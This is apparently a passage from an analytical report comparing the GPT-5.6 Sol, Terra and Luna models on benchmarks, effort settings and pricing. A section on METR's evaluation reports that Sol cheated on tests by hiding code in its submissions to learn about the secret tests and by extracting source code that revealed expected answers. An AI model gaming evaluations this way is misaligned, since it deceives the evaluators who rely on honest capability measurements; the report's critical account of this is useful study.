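OpenAI measured the scores but estimated the times and costs by simulating runs based on how its models behave in normal use. It warned that real results could differ substantially. It also assumed its fast API speeds for the times but its regular prices for the costs. Faster processing costs extra, so a customer may not be able to get the charted speed at the charted cost.

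For runs with several agents, OpenAI counted every agent's tokens towards the cost but based the time on the root agent alone. That is reasonable if the root agent's time includes waiting for the others, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether it does. If it doesn't, ultra would look faster than it is. The claim that ultra gets better results is therefore better supported than the claim that it gets them sooner, and neither result is strong evidence about tasks that are hard to divide.

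### Sol Pro

GPT-5.6 Sol Pro appears to be the ChatGPT counterpart of pro mode in the API. OpenAI has not explained what extra work the model does in pro mode. It tells developers they don't need to ask for several candidate answers, which may be a sign that the model already produces and compares them.

OpenAI recommends pro mode for complex optimisation, important code and deep analysis with clear criteria for a good answer. In one of its examples, a developer asks for a review of a plan to move a database, with the five most serious risks of data loss or a long outage listed in order. A small improvement in such a review could prevent an expensive accident.

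OpenAI suggests turning on pro mode while keeping the usual model and effort level, which makes it easier to see what pro mode adds. Sol is no longer the flagship, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still lists Sol Pro alongside a newer GPT-6 Pro that runs on Astra.

### Programmatic tool calling

Higher effort, ultra and pro mode all tend to use more tokens. GPT-5.6 also introduced programmatic tool calling, a way to use fewer tokens. Normally, when a model uses a tool such as a database search, the result goes into its context window, and the model reads it before deciding what to do next. An agent that retrieves 100 financial filings may have to read all of them, even if only six are from the right year.

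With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short JavaScript program that calls the tools. OpenAI runs the program in an isolated environment, where it can reach the outside world only through tools the developer has allowed. The program can fetch all 100 filings, discard those with the wrong date and return only the relevant transactions. The model then reads the result and does the part that needs judgement.

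OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* illustrates this with a stock check. The program looks up how many units are in stock and how many customers have requested at the same time. It then subtracts the stock from the requests, so the model doesn't need to reason about the subtraction, and reports a shortage if the result is above zero. With 42 units in stock and 31 requested, the shortage is zero.

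Ordinary tool calls are better when each result might change what the model does next, as in an open-ended search. OpenAI also recommends them for actions that need a person's approval and for answers that must keep their citations. Even when the program works correctly, the model can leave something important out of its final message, so developers need to check both the program and the message. Rogo, which makes AI tools for financial research, told OpenAI that the feature matched its quality standard with 21% fewer input tokens. That saving is useful but much smaller than the price difference between neighbouring tiers.

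Programmatic tool calling, multi-agent and pro mode carried over to GPT-6. Multi-agent was still in beta when OpenAI updated its example to use GPT-6.2 Sol.

### Choosing a combination

Users soon came up with their own rules for combining models and effort levels, and these conflicted. The software engineer Addy Osmani collected several of them in *Notes on GPT-5.6 "Sol"* in the week of the release. Pietro Schirano divided the work much as OpenAI does, using Sol at ultra for planning, Sol at medium for writing code, Terra at high for reading and searching a codebase, and Luna for chat and small jobs such as moving files.

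For coding agents, Raschka advised against using Sol below high effort and recommended Luna with more reasoning instead. He also doubted that ultra was worth its extra cost over max on Sol. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) gave general users nearly the opposite advice, recommending that they start with the best available model at the lowest effort and raise the effort if the answer isn't good enough.

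The advice differs partly because Raschka was comparing scores with API costs on a coding index, while the advice in Axios was for subscribers, who don't pay by the token and mainly want a good answer before they reach their usage limits. For a developer with a large bill, Raschka's approach is the better one to test first, and the July price cut made Luna even cheaper. But his rules come from a single index, and Osmani sensibly treats all of these rules as starting points for people's own tests.

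OpenAI has since simplified the choice in ordinary chat. On 6 August, it began using one version of Sol for both instant replies and deeper reasoning on the Plus and Pro plans, and added a Think button for harder questions. After GPT-6 arrived, users who selected it in ChatGPT got a single scale of Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. GPT-6 Sol handles every setting up to Extra High, and GPT-6 Pro uses Astra, so choosing Pro changes the model as well as the effort.

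## How far apart are the tiers in measured ability?

The gap between Sol and Luna depends heavily on the task. In the scores OpenAI published on 9 July 2026, Luna was about two points behind Sol at fixing real software and almost 25 points behind on research-level mathematics. Terra usually scored between them, sometimes nearly level with Sol and sometimes with Luna. Newer models have beaten many of Sol's scores.

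The table gives some of the results OpenAI published that day, as percentages, with GPT-5.5 for comparison. The gaps between the tiers are small in the first five rows and large in the rest.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix bugs and add features in real codebases | 64.6 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 59.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long professional jobs in 55 fields | 52.7 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 46.9 |
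| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 94.6 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| MMMU Pro, no tools | Answer college-level questions about images | 83 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 81.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Finish long engineering jobs in real codebases | 72.7 | 69.6 | 67.2 | 67 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer through its screen | 62.6 | 50.2 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 83 | 68.3 | 58.5 | 72.5 |
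| GeneBench Pro | Carry out long analyses of genetic data | 28.7 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 12 |
| MedChemBench | Solve medicinal chemistry problems | 48.3 | 35 | 30.4 | 35.5 |
| MRCR, 512K–1M tokens | Find one passage in a very long conversation | 73.8 | 72.5 | 41.3 | 74 |

OpenAI published no margins of error with these scores and gave no effort level for most of them, so a difference of a point or so may not reflect a real difference in ability. All the scores are for the July versions of the models.

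### Where Luna comes close to Sol

In SWE-Bench Pro, a model gets a real codebase and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to edit the code so that it passes a set of tests. All three GPT-5.6 models solved a little under two-thirds of the tasks, with Sol only 1.9 points above Luna. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80%, so many of the remaining tasks were within reach of a model of the time. The small gap therefore can't be explained by the benchmark being nearly solved, which often bunches scores together, as on GPQA Diamond, where even Luna got 92%.

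The gaps were a little wider on other coding tests. Luna scored 5.5 points below Sol on DeepSWE and 4.1 points below it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Sol scored 88.8%, Terra 87.4% and Luna 84.7%. Failure rates are more informative when scores are this high. Luna failed 15.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and Sol failed 11.2%, so Luna failed about a third more often.

On Agents' Last Exam, Terra and Luna were practically tied. Sol's score is less certain, because OpenAI's announcement gives it as 53.6 in the text and 52.7 in the table, and no footnote explains the difference. The text also puts Sol 13.1 points above Fable 5, which fits the table's 40.5 for Fable 5, so only Sol's score differs. OpenAI ran the test at more than one effort level, so the text may give Sol's best result and the table its result at one fixed setting. Two separate runs could also differ by this much.

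Sol scores well above Fable 5 with either number. The choice matters more when comparing Sol with Terra, which it leads by 2.3 points with one number and 3.2 with the other. At medium effort, Sol scored about 51.9, which is still 11.4 points above Fable 5 and higher than the table's scores for Terra and Luna.

### Where Sol pulls ahead

The gaps between the models were wider on harder mathematics problems. On Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark, Sol scored 14.7 points above Terra and 24.5 above Luna. On the easier Tiers 1 to 3, Sol scored 89%, Terra 84.9% and Luna 78.6%.

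Tier 4 seems to be a small test, though. The scores are consistent with Sol solving 34 of 41 problems, Terra 28 and Luna 24. If those counts are right, Sol's ten-problem lead over Luna is substantial, but a gap of a few points between two models could reflect only one or two problems.

OSWorld tests whether a model can use ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Sol scored 12.4 points higher than Terra and 17 points higher than Luna. Someone who wants an agent to fill in forms or move data between programs therefore has more reason to pay for Sol than someone who wants help with a codebase.

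The differences were also large in biology and chemistry. On GeneBench Pro, Sol scored more than two and a half times as high as Luna but failed over 70% of the time. The gap was smaller on LifeSciBench, a broader test of life-science research tasks, where Sol scored 59.9%, Terra 56% and Luna 51.2%.

GDPval-AA compares models' work on realistic professional tasks and turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Sol had 1,748 points, Terra 1,593 and Luna 1,592. By the usual Elo formula, Sol's lead of about 155 points means it would win about 71% of direct comparisons with either of the other two. Terra and Luna would each win about half of their comparisons with each other.

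Terra did much better than Luna on Big Finance Bench, with 51% against 36%, and was only two points behind Sol. But Luna scored slightly higher than Terra on a few tests. It got 63.1% to Terra's 62.3% on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, and 53.4% to 53.1% on Toolathlon, which tests the use of many different tools.

No simple rule predicts all these gaps. The three models scored close together on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long jobs, so long jobs don't always favour Sol. Specialist knowledge may explain some of the gaps, since a larger model can store more of it and the gaps in biology and chemistry were wide, but it doesn't explain the OSWorld results.

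### Very long inputs

All three models accept the same amount of text, but Luna often fails to recall its contents accurately. In MRCR, OpenAI's test of finding passages in long conversations, each conversation contains several nearly identical requests. For instance, a user might ask for eight poems about the same animal, and the model must then reproduce the fifth one exactly. A model that remembers only the general subject will usually pick the wrong poem.

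On inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, Sol scored 73.8%, Terra 72.5% and Luna 41.3%. OpenAI reports the same 41.3% for Luna at half that length, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake. If the figures are correct, the longer input lowered Sol's and Terra's scores by about 17 points each but didn't change Luna's, perhaps because its score was already low.

Luna did better on GraphWalks, which gives the model a description of a large network and asks it to find the points a given number of steps from a starting point. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, Luna scored 81.3%, Terra 76.9% and Sol 90.7%. At a million tokens, Luna fell to 51.2%, while Terra scored 71.2% and Sol 77.1%. Luna can handle some kinds of long input, but it is risky for jobs that depend on telling similar passages apart, such as comparing drafts of a contract.

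### Does Terra match GPT-5.5?

OpenAI called Terra competitive with GPT-5.5 when it announced the family in June. A month later, *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) made the stronger claim that Terra performs as well as GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index supports this, with scores of 55 for Terra and 54.8 for GPT-5.5. But on FrontierMath Tier 4, Terra scored 68.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 72.5%. Outside cybersecurity and AI research, OpenAI published 30 results for both models, and Terra was ahead on 21.

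Some of Terra's leads were large. It scored 62.3% on BenchCAD, compared with 44.4% for GPT-5.5, and nearly doubled GPT-5.5's score on GeneBench Pro. Seven of its nine losses were by 1.5 points or less. The exceptions were FrontierMath Tier 4 and Toolathlon, where it was 2.5 points behind.

Terra was behind GPT-5.5 on all three academic results and all three results for understanding images and documents, but ahead on all four coding tests and all four computer-use tests. So for someone replacing GPT-5.5 in a coding agent, Terra was probably a small improvement at half the launch price. For difficult mathematics, it was probably a small step down, though the Tier 4 gap may be only a problem or two.

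Luna was ahead of GPT-5.5 on 12 of the same 30 results, including SWE-Bench Pro and Agents' Last Exam. Sol was ahead on 29 and trailed by 0.2 points on the other, MRCR at its longest inputs.

### Where Sol trailed its rivals

Sol scored 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (69.2%), Fable 5 (80%) and Mythos 5 (80.3%), although OpenAI presented Sol as the new leader in coding. The gap between Sol and Fable 5 was eight times the gap between Sol and Luna.

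Two other coding tests reversed the SWE-Bench Pro result. Sol scored 72.7% on DeepSWE, compared with 69.7% for Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Sol was 5.7 points above Fable 5 and just ahead of Mythos 5, which scored 88%. Looking only at SWE-Bench Pro, or only at the other two tests, would give a misleading comparison of the companies.

Sol also scored lower than Fable 5 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (83% to 87.8%) and Toolathlon (58% to 61.7%). It was narrowly behind on GDPval-AA and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

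Several rival scores are missing. OpenAI called Sol's 62.6% on OSWorld 2.0 a new record, and Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%, but the results include no OSWorld score for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Sol also leads on GeneBench Pro, but OpenAI left Fable 5 out of that comparison, explaining that the model refuses most of the questions.

### Scores and costs from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested all three tiers before the public release, with OpenAI's cooperation. Its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gives Sol 59 points on the Intelligence Index, Terra 55 and Luna 51, all at max effort. OpenAI's table contains the same scores with an extra decimal place, so at least some of its numbers come from outside the company, and the two publications don't independently confirm each other.

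At launch prices, an average task on the index cost $1.04 with Sol, $0.55 with Terra and $0.21 with Luna. Sol cost about five times as much as Luna and scored eight points higher. On the company's Coding Agent Index, Sol, Terra and Luna scored 80, 77 and 75, and Luna again cost about 80% less per task than Sol. Luna also scored higher than Opus 4.8, which OpenAI lists at 72.5.

According to Artificial Analysis, Sol came within a point of Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at about a third of the cost. OpenAI put Sol's cost at roughly half of Fable 5's, possibly because it estimated costs by simulation.

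OpenAI also emphasised how few tokens Sol needed. Artificial Analysis found that Sol used fewer than most models of similar ability, but only slightly fewer than GPT-5.5, at 15,000 output tokens per task compared with 16,000.

The most revealing result may be from AA-Briefcase, a test based on complex office projects. Sol's presentations and spreadsheets were the most attractive of any model's, but it met only 42% of the graders' requirements, compared with 56% for Fable 5. Its analysis also scored lower, at 1,592 Elo to Fable 5's 1,764. A polished slide deck from Sol is therefore not a reliable sign that the contents are right.

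Sol was also slightly more likely than GPT-5.5 to answer correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, but its hallucination rate was higher. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. A later comparison with GPT-6 Astra put Sol's rate at 92% at max effort. If a model with this rate answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would get about 37 of the others wrong and decline to answer about three.

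### Can more effort make up for a smaller model?

Four days after the release, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) reported that for every Terra effort level, some setting of Sol or Luna either scored higher at no extra cost or matched Terra's score for less.

The company has since moved to version 4.3.2 of its index, which is harder. It has published results by effort level in *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, *GPT-5.6 Terra vs K2-V2* and *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5*. The table gives each model's score, followed by its average cost per task. Sol's and Luna's costs reflect OpenAI's later price cuts.

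| Effort level | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 47 ($1.99) | 42 ($1.40) | 37 ($0.18) |
| xhigh | 44 ($1.18) | 38 ($0.63) | 35 ($0.09) |
| high | 42 ($0.81) | 34 ($0.34) | 32 ($0.04) |
| medium | 39 ($0.50) | 30 ($0.18) | 25 ($0.02) |
| low | 33 ($0.26) | 27 ($0.14) | 21 ($0.01) |
| none | 28 (no cost given) | 21 ($0.14) | 16 ($0.01) |

Luna, a smaller model, can beat Sol when Sol runs at low effort. Luna at xhigh scored two points more than Sol at low, for about a third of the cost. Luna at max scored four points more and was still cheaper. But no Luna setting matched Sol at medium.

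Effort mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Raising effort from low to max added 16 points to Luna's score, more than the gap between Luna and Sol at any shared effort level. This explains why people who tried the same tier could form very different opinions of it.

On this index, Luna at extra-high effort scored 35 and Sol at medium effort scored 39. Raschka suggested that Luna might beat Sol at these settings, but he based that on the Coding Agent Index, and Luna is closer to Sol in coding than in most other work. Luna cost less than a fifth as much, so it could still be the better value.

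Terra did no better than in July. Terra at max tied with Sol at high but cost $1.40 per task, compared with $0.81 for Sol. Terra at xhigh scored a point below Sol at medium and cost more. Luna was a better bargain than Terra's lower settings, and Luna at high beat Terra at medium for less than a quarter of the cost.

The disadvantage of high effort is a longer wait before the response begins. Luna took about 123 seconds to start responding at max and about 35 at xhigh, while Sol at low took less than four. Luna's delays would be acceptable for sorting documents overnight but not for answering a customer on the phone. Once started, Luna is the fastest of the three, producing about 159 tokens a second at max, compared with 123 for Terra and 73 for Sol.

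Terra has a small niche where response time matters. At medium effort it started responding in under two seconds, while Luna at high effort took almost ten. Terra is also far better than Luna at finding passages in long conversations, and did much better on Big Finance Bench. For jobs like these, an index that averages ten evaluations isn't enough to choose between them. For general use, though, Terra is hard to recommend on these figures to developers who can choose freely among all three models and their effort levels.

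### Cheating on METR's tests

METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure how long a task Sol could handle. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR (2026) could not settle on a figure because Sol cheated too often. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

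If METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. If it counted them as successes, the estimate was above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the range was 13 to 11,400 hours because few of the longest tasks remained. METR considered none of these numbers reliable. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

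OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR published this result only for Sol, so it can't be used to compare the tiers. It is also a reason for caution about other coding scores, since undetected cheating inflates a model's score.

### ARC Prize and the effect of test settings

The ARC-AGI benchmarks come from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well models deal with unfamiliar problems. The first two are visual puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from a few examples. In the third, models play simple two-dimensional games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation, describes it as a test of exploring an environment, understanding it, identifying a goal and planning how to reach it.

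ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 as the best score for the GPT-5.6 family in July. A version of Luna dated 30 July scored 59.6%. On the older ARC-AGI-1, the family's best score was 97.5% and Luna's was 90.7%. As on FrontierMath, the smaller model fell further behind on the harder test.

The tiers look even further apart on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's table gives Sol 7.78%, Terra 0.8% and Luna 0.18%, but these scores are weak evidence of the models' abilities. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders found that the official test software discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol had to work out each game again from a record of its moves and some short notes. When the record grew too long, the software also deleted the oldest part.

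Bigio and Sanders let Sol keep its reasoning and had older material summarised instead of deleted. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but these are ordinary API settings that it also uses in its own products. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out software built specifically for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every API user. OpenAI published the new result only for Sol, so it is unclear how much these settings would help Terra or Luna.

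### Which models have passed these scores?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, about two weeks after GPT-5.6 became public. It scored 51 on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, four points above Sol, but cost $5.86 per task at max effort, almost three times as much as Sol.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI reported that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 15 points above Sol and about as high as the test can measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. Astra also led Sol by about 90 Elo points on AA-Briefcase and scored 69% to Sol's 60% on a test of automating business tasks. Sol still made the best-looking documents of any model.

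GPT-6 Astra's lead over Sol depends on the version of the Intelligence Index. *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* gives Astra 53 points and Sol 47 on version 4.3. On the older version 4.1.1, both scored 61, according to *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* and *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3*. The older tests had probably become too easy to separate the best models. The gaps within the GPT-5.6 family hardly changed. In every version, Terra scored four or five points below Sol, and Luna scored eight to ten points below Sol.

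On ARC-AGI-3, the newest models score far higher than Sol. The GPT-6 family reached 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. Luna's scores remain closer to those of newer small models. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October, scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, within two points of the July version of Luna on both.

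## What does each tier cost, and why did the prices fall?

OpenAI cut the price of all three GPT-5.6 models within about six weeks of their public release. Luna became 80% cheaper and Terra 20% cheaper. Sol's price fell temporarily, by 20% for input and by a third for output. OpenAI attributes the cuts to cheaper ways of running the models, some of which Sol helped develop. The savings it has published could explain Terra's cut but are far too small to explain Luna's.

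### Prices from June to November 2026

OpenAI announced its launch prices with the limited preview on 26 June and kept them for the public release on 9 July. The table gives API prices in dollars per million tokens, with input first and output second.

| From | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2026 | $5 / $30 | $2.50 / $15 | $1 / $6 |
| 30 July 2026 | $5 / $30 | $2 / $12 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
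| 21 August 2026 | $4 / $20 | $2 / $12 | $0.20 / $1.20 |

VeitB (2026) announced the August cut on OpenAI's developer forum in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* and said it would last three months. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) lists the same prices and calls them promotional. These prices still applied on 22 September, when Franzen (2026) compared them with the next generation's prices in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*.

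OpenAI had promised Sol's lower price until at least 21 November. On that day, its price list, *Flagship models*, gave 30 November as the end of the offer. Unless OpenAI extended the offer again, Sol went back to $5 and $30 in December. A developer on the forum had guessed in August that a new model might arrive before the discount ended, and GPT-6 Sol was released before then at $2 and $10.

From 30 July, Terra and Luna used up less of a paid plan's allowance in Codex and ChatGPT Work. In August, OpenAI made Sol cheaper for people who buy extra credits, but did not change the usage included in Plus, Pro and Business plans.

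GPT-5.6 Cyber, the specialist security model, cost $12.50 for input and $75 for output in late August, two and a half times Sol's launch price.

### What an example job costs

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer 100 customer complaints. For each one, the model reads a 9,000-token handbook of the shop's policies and 1,000 tokens about the complaint, then writes 2,000 tokens, including its reasoning. The whole job uses a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

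At Sol's launch prices, the input would have cost $5 and the output $6, or $11 in total. Output made up a sixth of the tokens but more than half of the bill. The table's last column shows the cost of sending the ten hardest complaints to Sol and the other 90 to Luna.

| From | All Sol | All Terra | All Luna | 10% Sol, 90% Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2026 | $11.00 | $5.50 | $2.20 | $3.08 |
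| 30 July 2026 | $11.00 | $4.40 | $0.44 | $1.50 |
| 21 August 2026 | $8.00 | $4.40 | $0.44 | $1.20 |

After the July cut, the mixed job cost about a third as much as using Terra for everything. The shop could have sent up to 37 of the 100 complaints to Sol before the mixture cost more than Terra. In August that number rose to 52. The mixture is better only if the shop can tell in advance which complaints are hard.

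If it can't, it could try Luna on everything and send only the failures to Sol. At launch, Luna had to succeed on more than 20% of the complaints for this to cost less than sending them all straight to Sol. From 30 July, the threshold was 4%. But a person or a program has to recognise the failures. That is easy with code that can be tested, but much harder with a polite reply that gets the refund policy wrong. If an employee checks the replies, a few minutes of their time would cost more than all of Luna's tokens.

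### Why real bills differ

The example assumes that all three models use the same number of tokens, but often they don't. A smaller model may take more steps or reason for longer to reach the same answer.

Artificial Analysis' measurements show both patterns. At launch, the average task on the company's index cost a fifth as much with Luna as with Sol. Luna's tokens were also a fifth of the price, so the two models must have used roughly the same number. On the later, harder version of the index, Luna at max effort cost about one-eleventh as much as Sol. By then its tokens cost between one-seventeenth and one-twentieth as much as Sol's, so it probably used 1.5 to 1.8 times as many.

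The difference may be larger on long jobs. According to EWM, a Swiss site, OpenAI claimed at launch that Terra and Luna both beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam at about one-sixteenth of the cost. Luna's tokens then cost 40% as much as Terra's, so if the two models' total costs were equal, Luna used about two and a half times as many tokens. OpenAI's later claim that Luna beats Fable 5 for almost 99% less is consistent with the one-sixteenth figure, because a fifth of one-sixteenth is one-eightieth, or 1.25%. These costs are rounded estimates, and OpenAI may have run Terra and Luna at different effort levels.

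OpenAI also charges more for long requests. If a request contains more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and charges one and a half times the output price for the whole request, not just the part above the limit. The shop's requests are far too short to trigger this surcharge, but a job of the same total size, split into two requests with half a million input tokens each, would have cost $14 on Sol in late August instead of $8.

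Each web search costs one cent on every tier, plus the cost of the tokens the model reads from the results. With 44 searches, the shop would pay as much in search fees as for all of Luna's other work, so switching from Sol to Luna saves a smaller percentage on jobs that need many searches. Images can cost more than expected. A developer in the forum thread *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna* tested image inputs and found that all the GPT-5.6 models billed 20% more tokens than OpenAI's documentation implied.

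### How caching lowers the input bill

The shop sends the same handbook with all 100 complaints. Without caching, the model would process it from the beginning each time. With caching, OpenAI stores the results of the model's calculations on the handbook and reuses them for the next request.

Storing text, known as a cache write, costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price. In the preview announcement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said it was introducing the charge for writes with GPT-5.6. It also promised that stored text would stay available for at least 30 minutes and that developers could mark where the reusable part of a request ends.

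At the late-August prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the input for the example job on Sol would cost:

- $0.045 to store the 9,000-token handbook once
- $0.356 to read it back 99 times
- $0.40 for the 100,000 tokens about the complaints, at the normal price

With caching, the input costs about $0.80 instead of $4. Caching doesn't reduce the $4 for output, so the total falls from $8 to $4.80. On Luna, the total falls from $0.44 to $0.28.

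Storing text and never reusing it costs 25% more than sending it normally. A single reuse makes up for this, because one write and one read together cost 1.35 times the normal price of sending the text once, while sending it twice in full costs double that price. If the shop's requests are too far apart, it may have to pay for another write.

The savings are larger for agents, which resend their instructions and full history at each step. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 5,000 at each later step sends 2.775 million input tokens over 30 requests, but only 165,000 of them are new. On Sol in late August, this input would have cost $11.10 without caching and about $1.87 with it.

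Caching only works if the start of the request is exactly the same as before. A program that puts the current time above the handbook would change the beginning of every request and lose the discount. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency*, Codex and ChatGPT Work avoid this by adding new material only at the end and always listing the available tools in the same order.

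### Paying more for speed, or less for waiting

On 30 July, OpenAI also introduced Fast mode in the API to replace its Priority Processing service. Fast mode runs Sol at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price, and OpenAI says the model is just as intelligent in this mode. The company's August price list also includes Fast mode for Terra and Luna at twice their standard prices, but OpenAI gave the 2.5-times figure only for Sol.

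Artificial Analysis measured Sol at 73 tokens a second, so a 2,000-token answer for the shop would take about 27 seconds. Fast mode could cut this to 11 seconds but raise the cost from 8 cents to 16 at August prices. That may be worth it if a customer is waiting in a chat window. For a large batch of complaints, the shop could instead send many requests at once and finish sooner without paying extra.

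Developers who don't need an answer right away could pay half the standard price through OpenAI's Batch and Flex services. In late August, the example job would have cost $4 on Sol this way, or 22 cents on Luna.

At the preview, OpenAI also planned to offer very fast processing by Cerebras, a company that makes unusually large AI chips. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave July as the starting date. OpenAI's late-August price list has no separate rate for a Cerebras service, so it is unclear what an ordinary API customer would have paid for it.

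### How Sol helped to make the models cheaper to run

OpenAI published its explanation for the July cuts a day before it announced them. Its engineers had used Sol, working in Codex, to improve the software that runs the models.

Part of this work was on kernels, the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on graphics chips. Even when each calculation is quick, a chip can sit idle while data moves or another step finishes. Sol looked for calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, and then rewrote the kernels. OpenAI says that this and other kernel improvements reduced the total cost of serving its models by 20%. The company also uses a tool called FpSan to check the new code for arithmetic errors.

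Sol also improved speculative decoding. A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. With speculative decoding, a much smaller draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. If the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens in a single run. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model. It also started and monitored the training, and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. OpenAI reports that token generation became over 15% more efficient.

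The third area was load balancing, or deciding which machines handle which requests. Sol analysed OpenAI's traffic, found where work was unevenly distributed, and tested other ways of routing it. OpenAI says these changes "dramatically reduced" its costs but doesn't say by how much.

All of this comes from OpenAI, which had just launched Sol and had an incentive to make its engineering look impressive. OpenAI says people led the process, so Sol worked autonomously only on tasks within a larger project. It doesn't say how much its engineers would have achieved without Sol, or whether the savings were equally large for all three models.

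OpenAI also changed Codex and ChatGPT Work so that jobs need fewer tokens. For example, the software normally cuts off the output of any one tool at 10,000 tokens so that a long log file doesn't fill the context window. These changes help users of those products, but they don't lower the price per token for developers whose own software calls the API.

### Why did Luna become 80% cheaper?

If the 20% and 15% gains were fully separate and both applied to Luna, its running cost would fall by about 30% (0.8 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70). To match an 80% price cut, OpenAI would have needed to reduce the remaining cost by another 71%. Even the 30% may be too high, since Sol's work on speculative decoding was on its own draft model and may not have helped Luna.

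The sizes of the cuts are also hard to explain by efficiency alone. OpenAI links most of the engineering work to Sol, but Sol's price didn't change in July. Terra's 20% cut is the only one that matches a published saving. Luna may have benefited more than the larger models from load balancing or other improvements, but OpenAI has given no evidence of that.

OpenAI also wrote that the lower prices reflected years of improvements. But Luna had been on public sale for only three weeks, and OpenAI presumably factored in most of those improvements when it set the launch price. As Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* points out, price cuts often come months after a model's launch.

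Observers outside OpenAI most often attribute the price cuts to competition. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) links the July cuts to cheaper Chinese models and customers worried about rising bills. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek were winning users from Silicon Valley to Europe. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Several companies can then sell access to the same model, which tends to push its price down towards the cost of running it.

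OpenAI also faced pressure from Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models but had begun to promote its own MAI models as cheaper alternatives, according to The Decoder. Anthropic had just released Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5.

Franzen's price list from 22 September shows how Luna's price compared with those of the Chinese models. The table applies those prices to the shop's 100 complaints, without caching, and adds Luna's launch price for comparison.

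| Model | Price per million tokens | Example job |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $0.14 / $0.28 | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak hours | $0.30 / $1.20 | $0.54 |
| MiniMax-M3 | $0.30 / $1.20 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | $1 / $6 | $2.20 |
| Z.AI GLM-5.3 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $2.28 |

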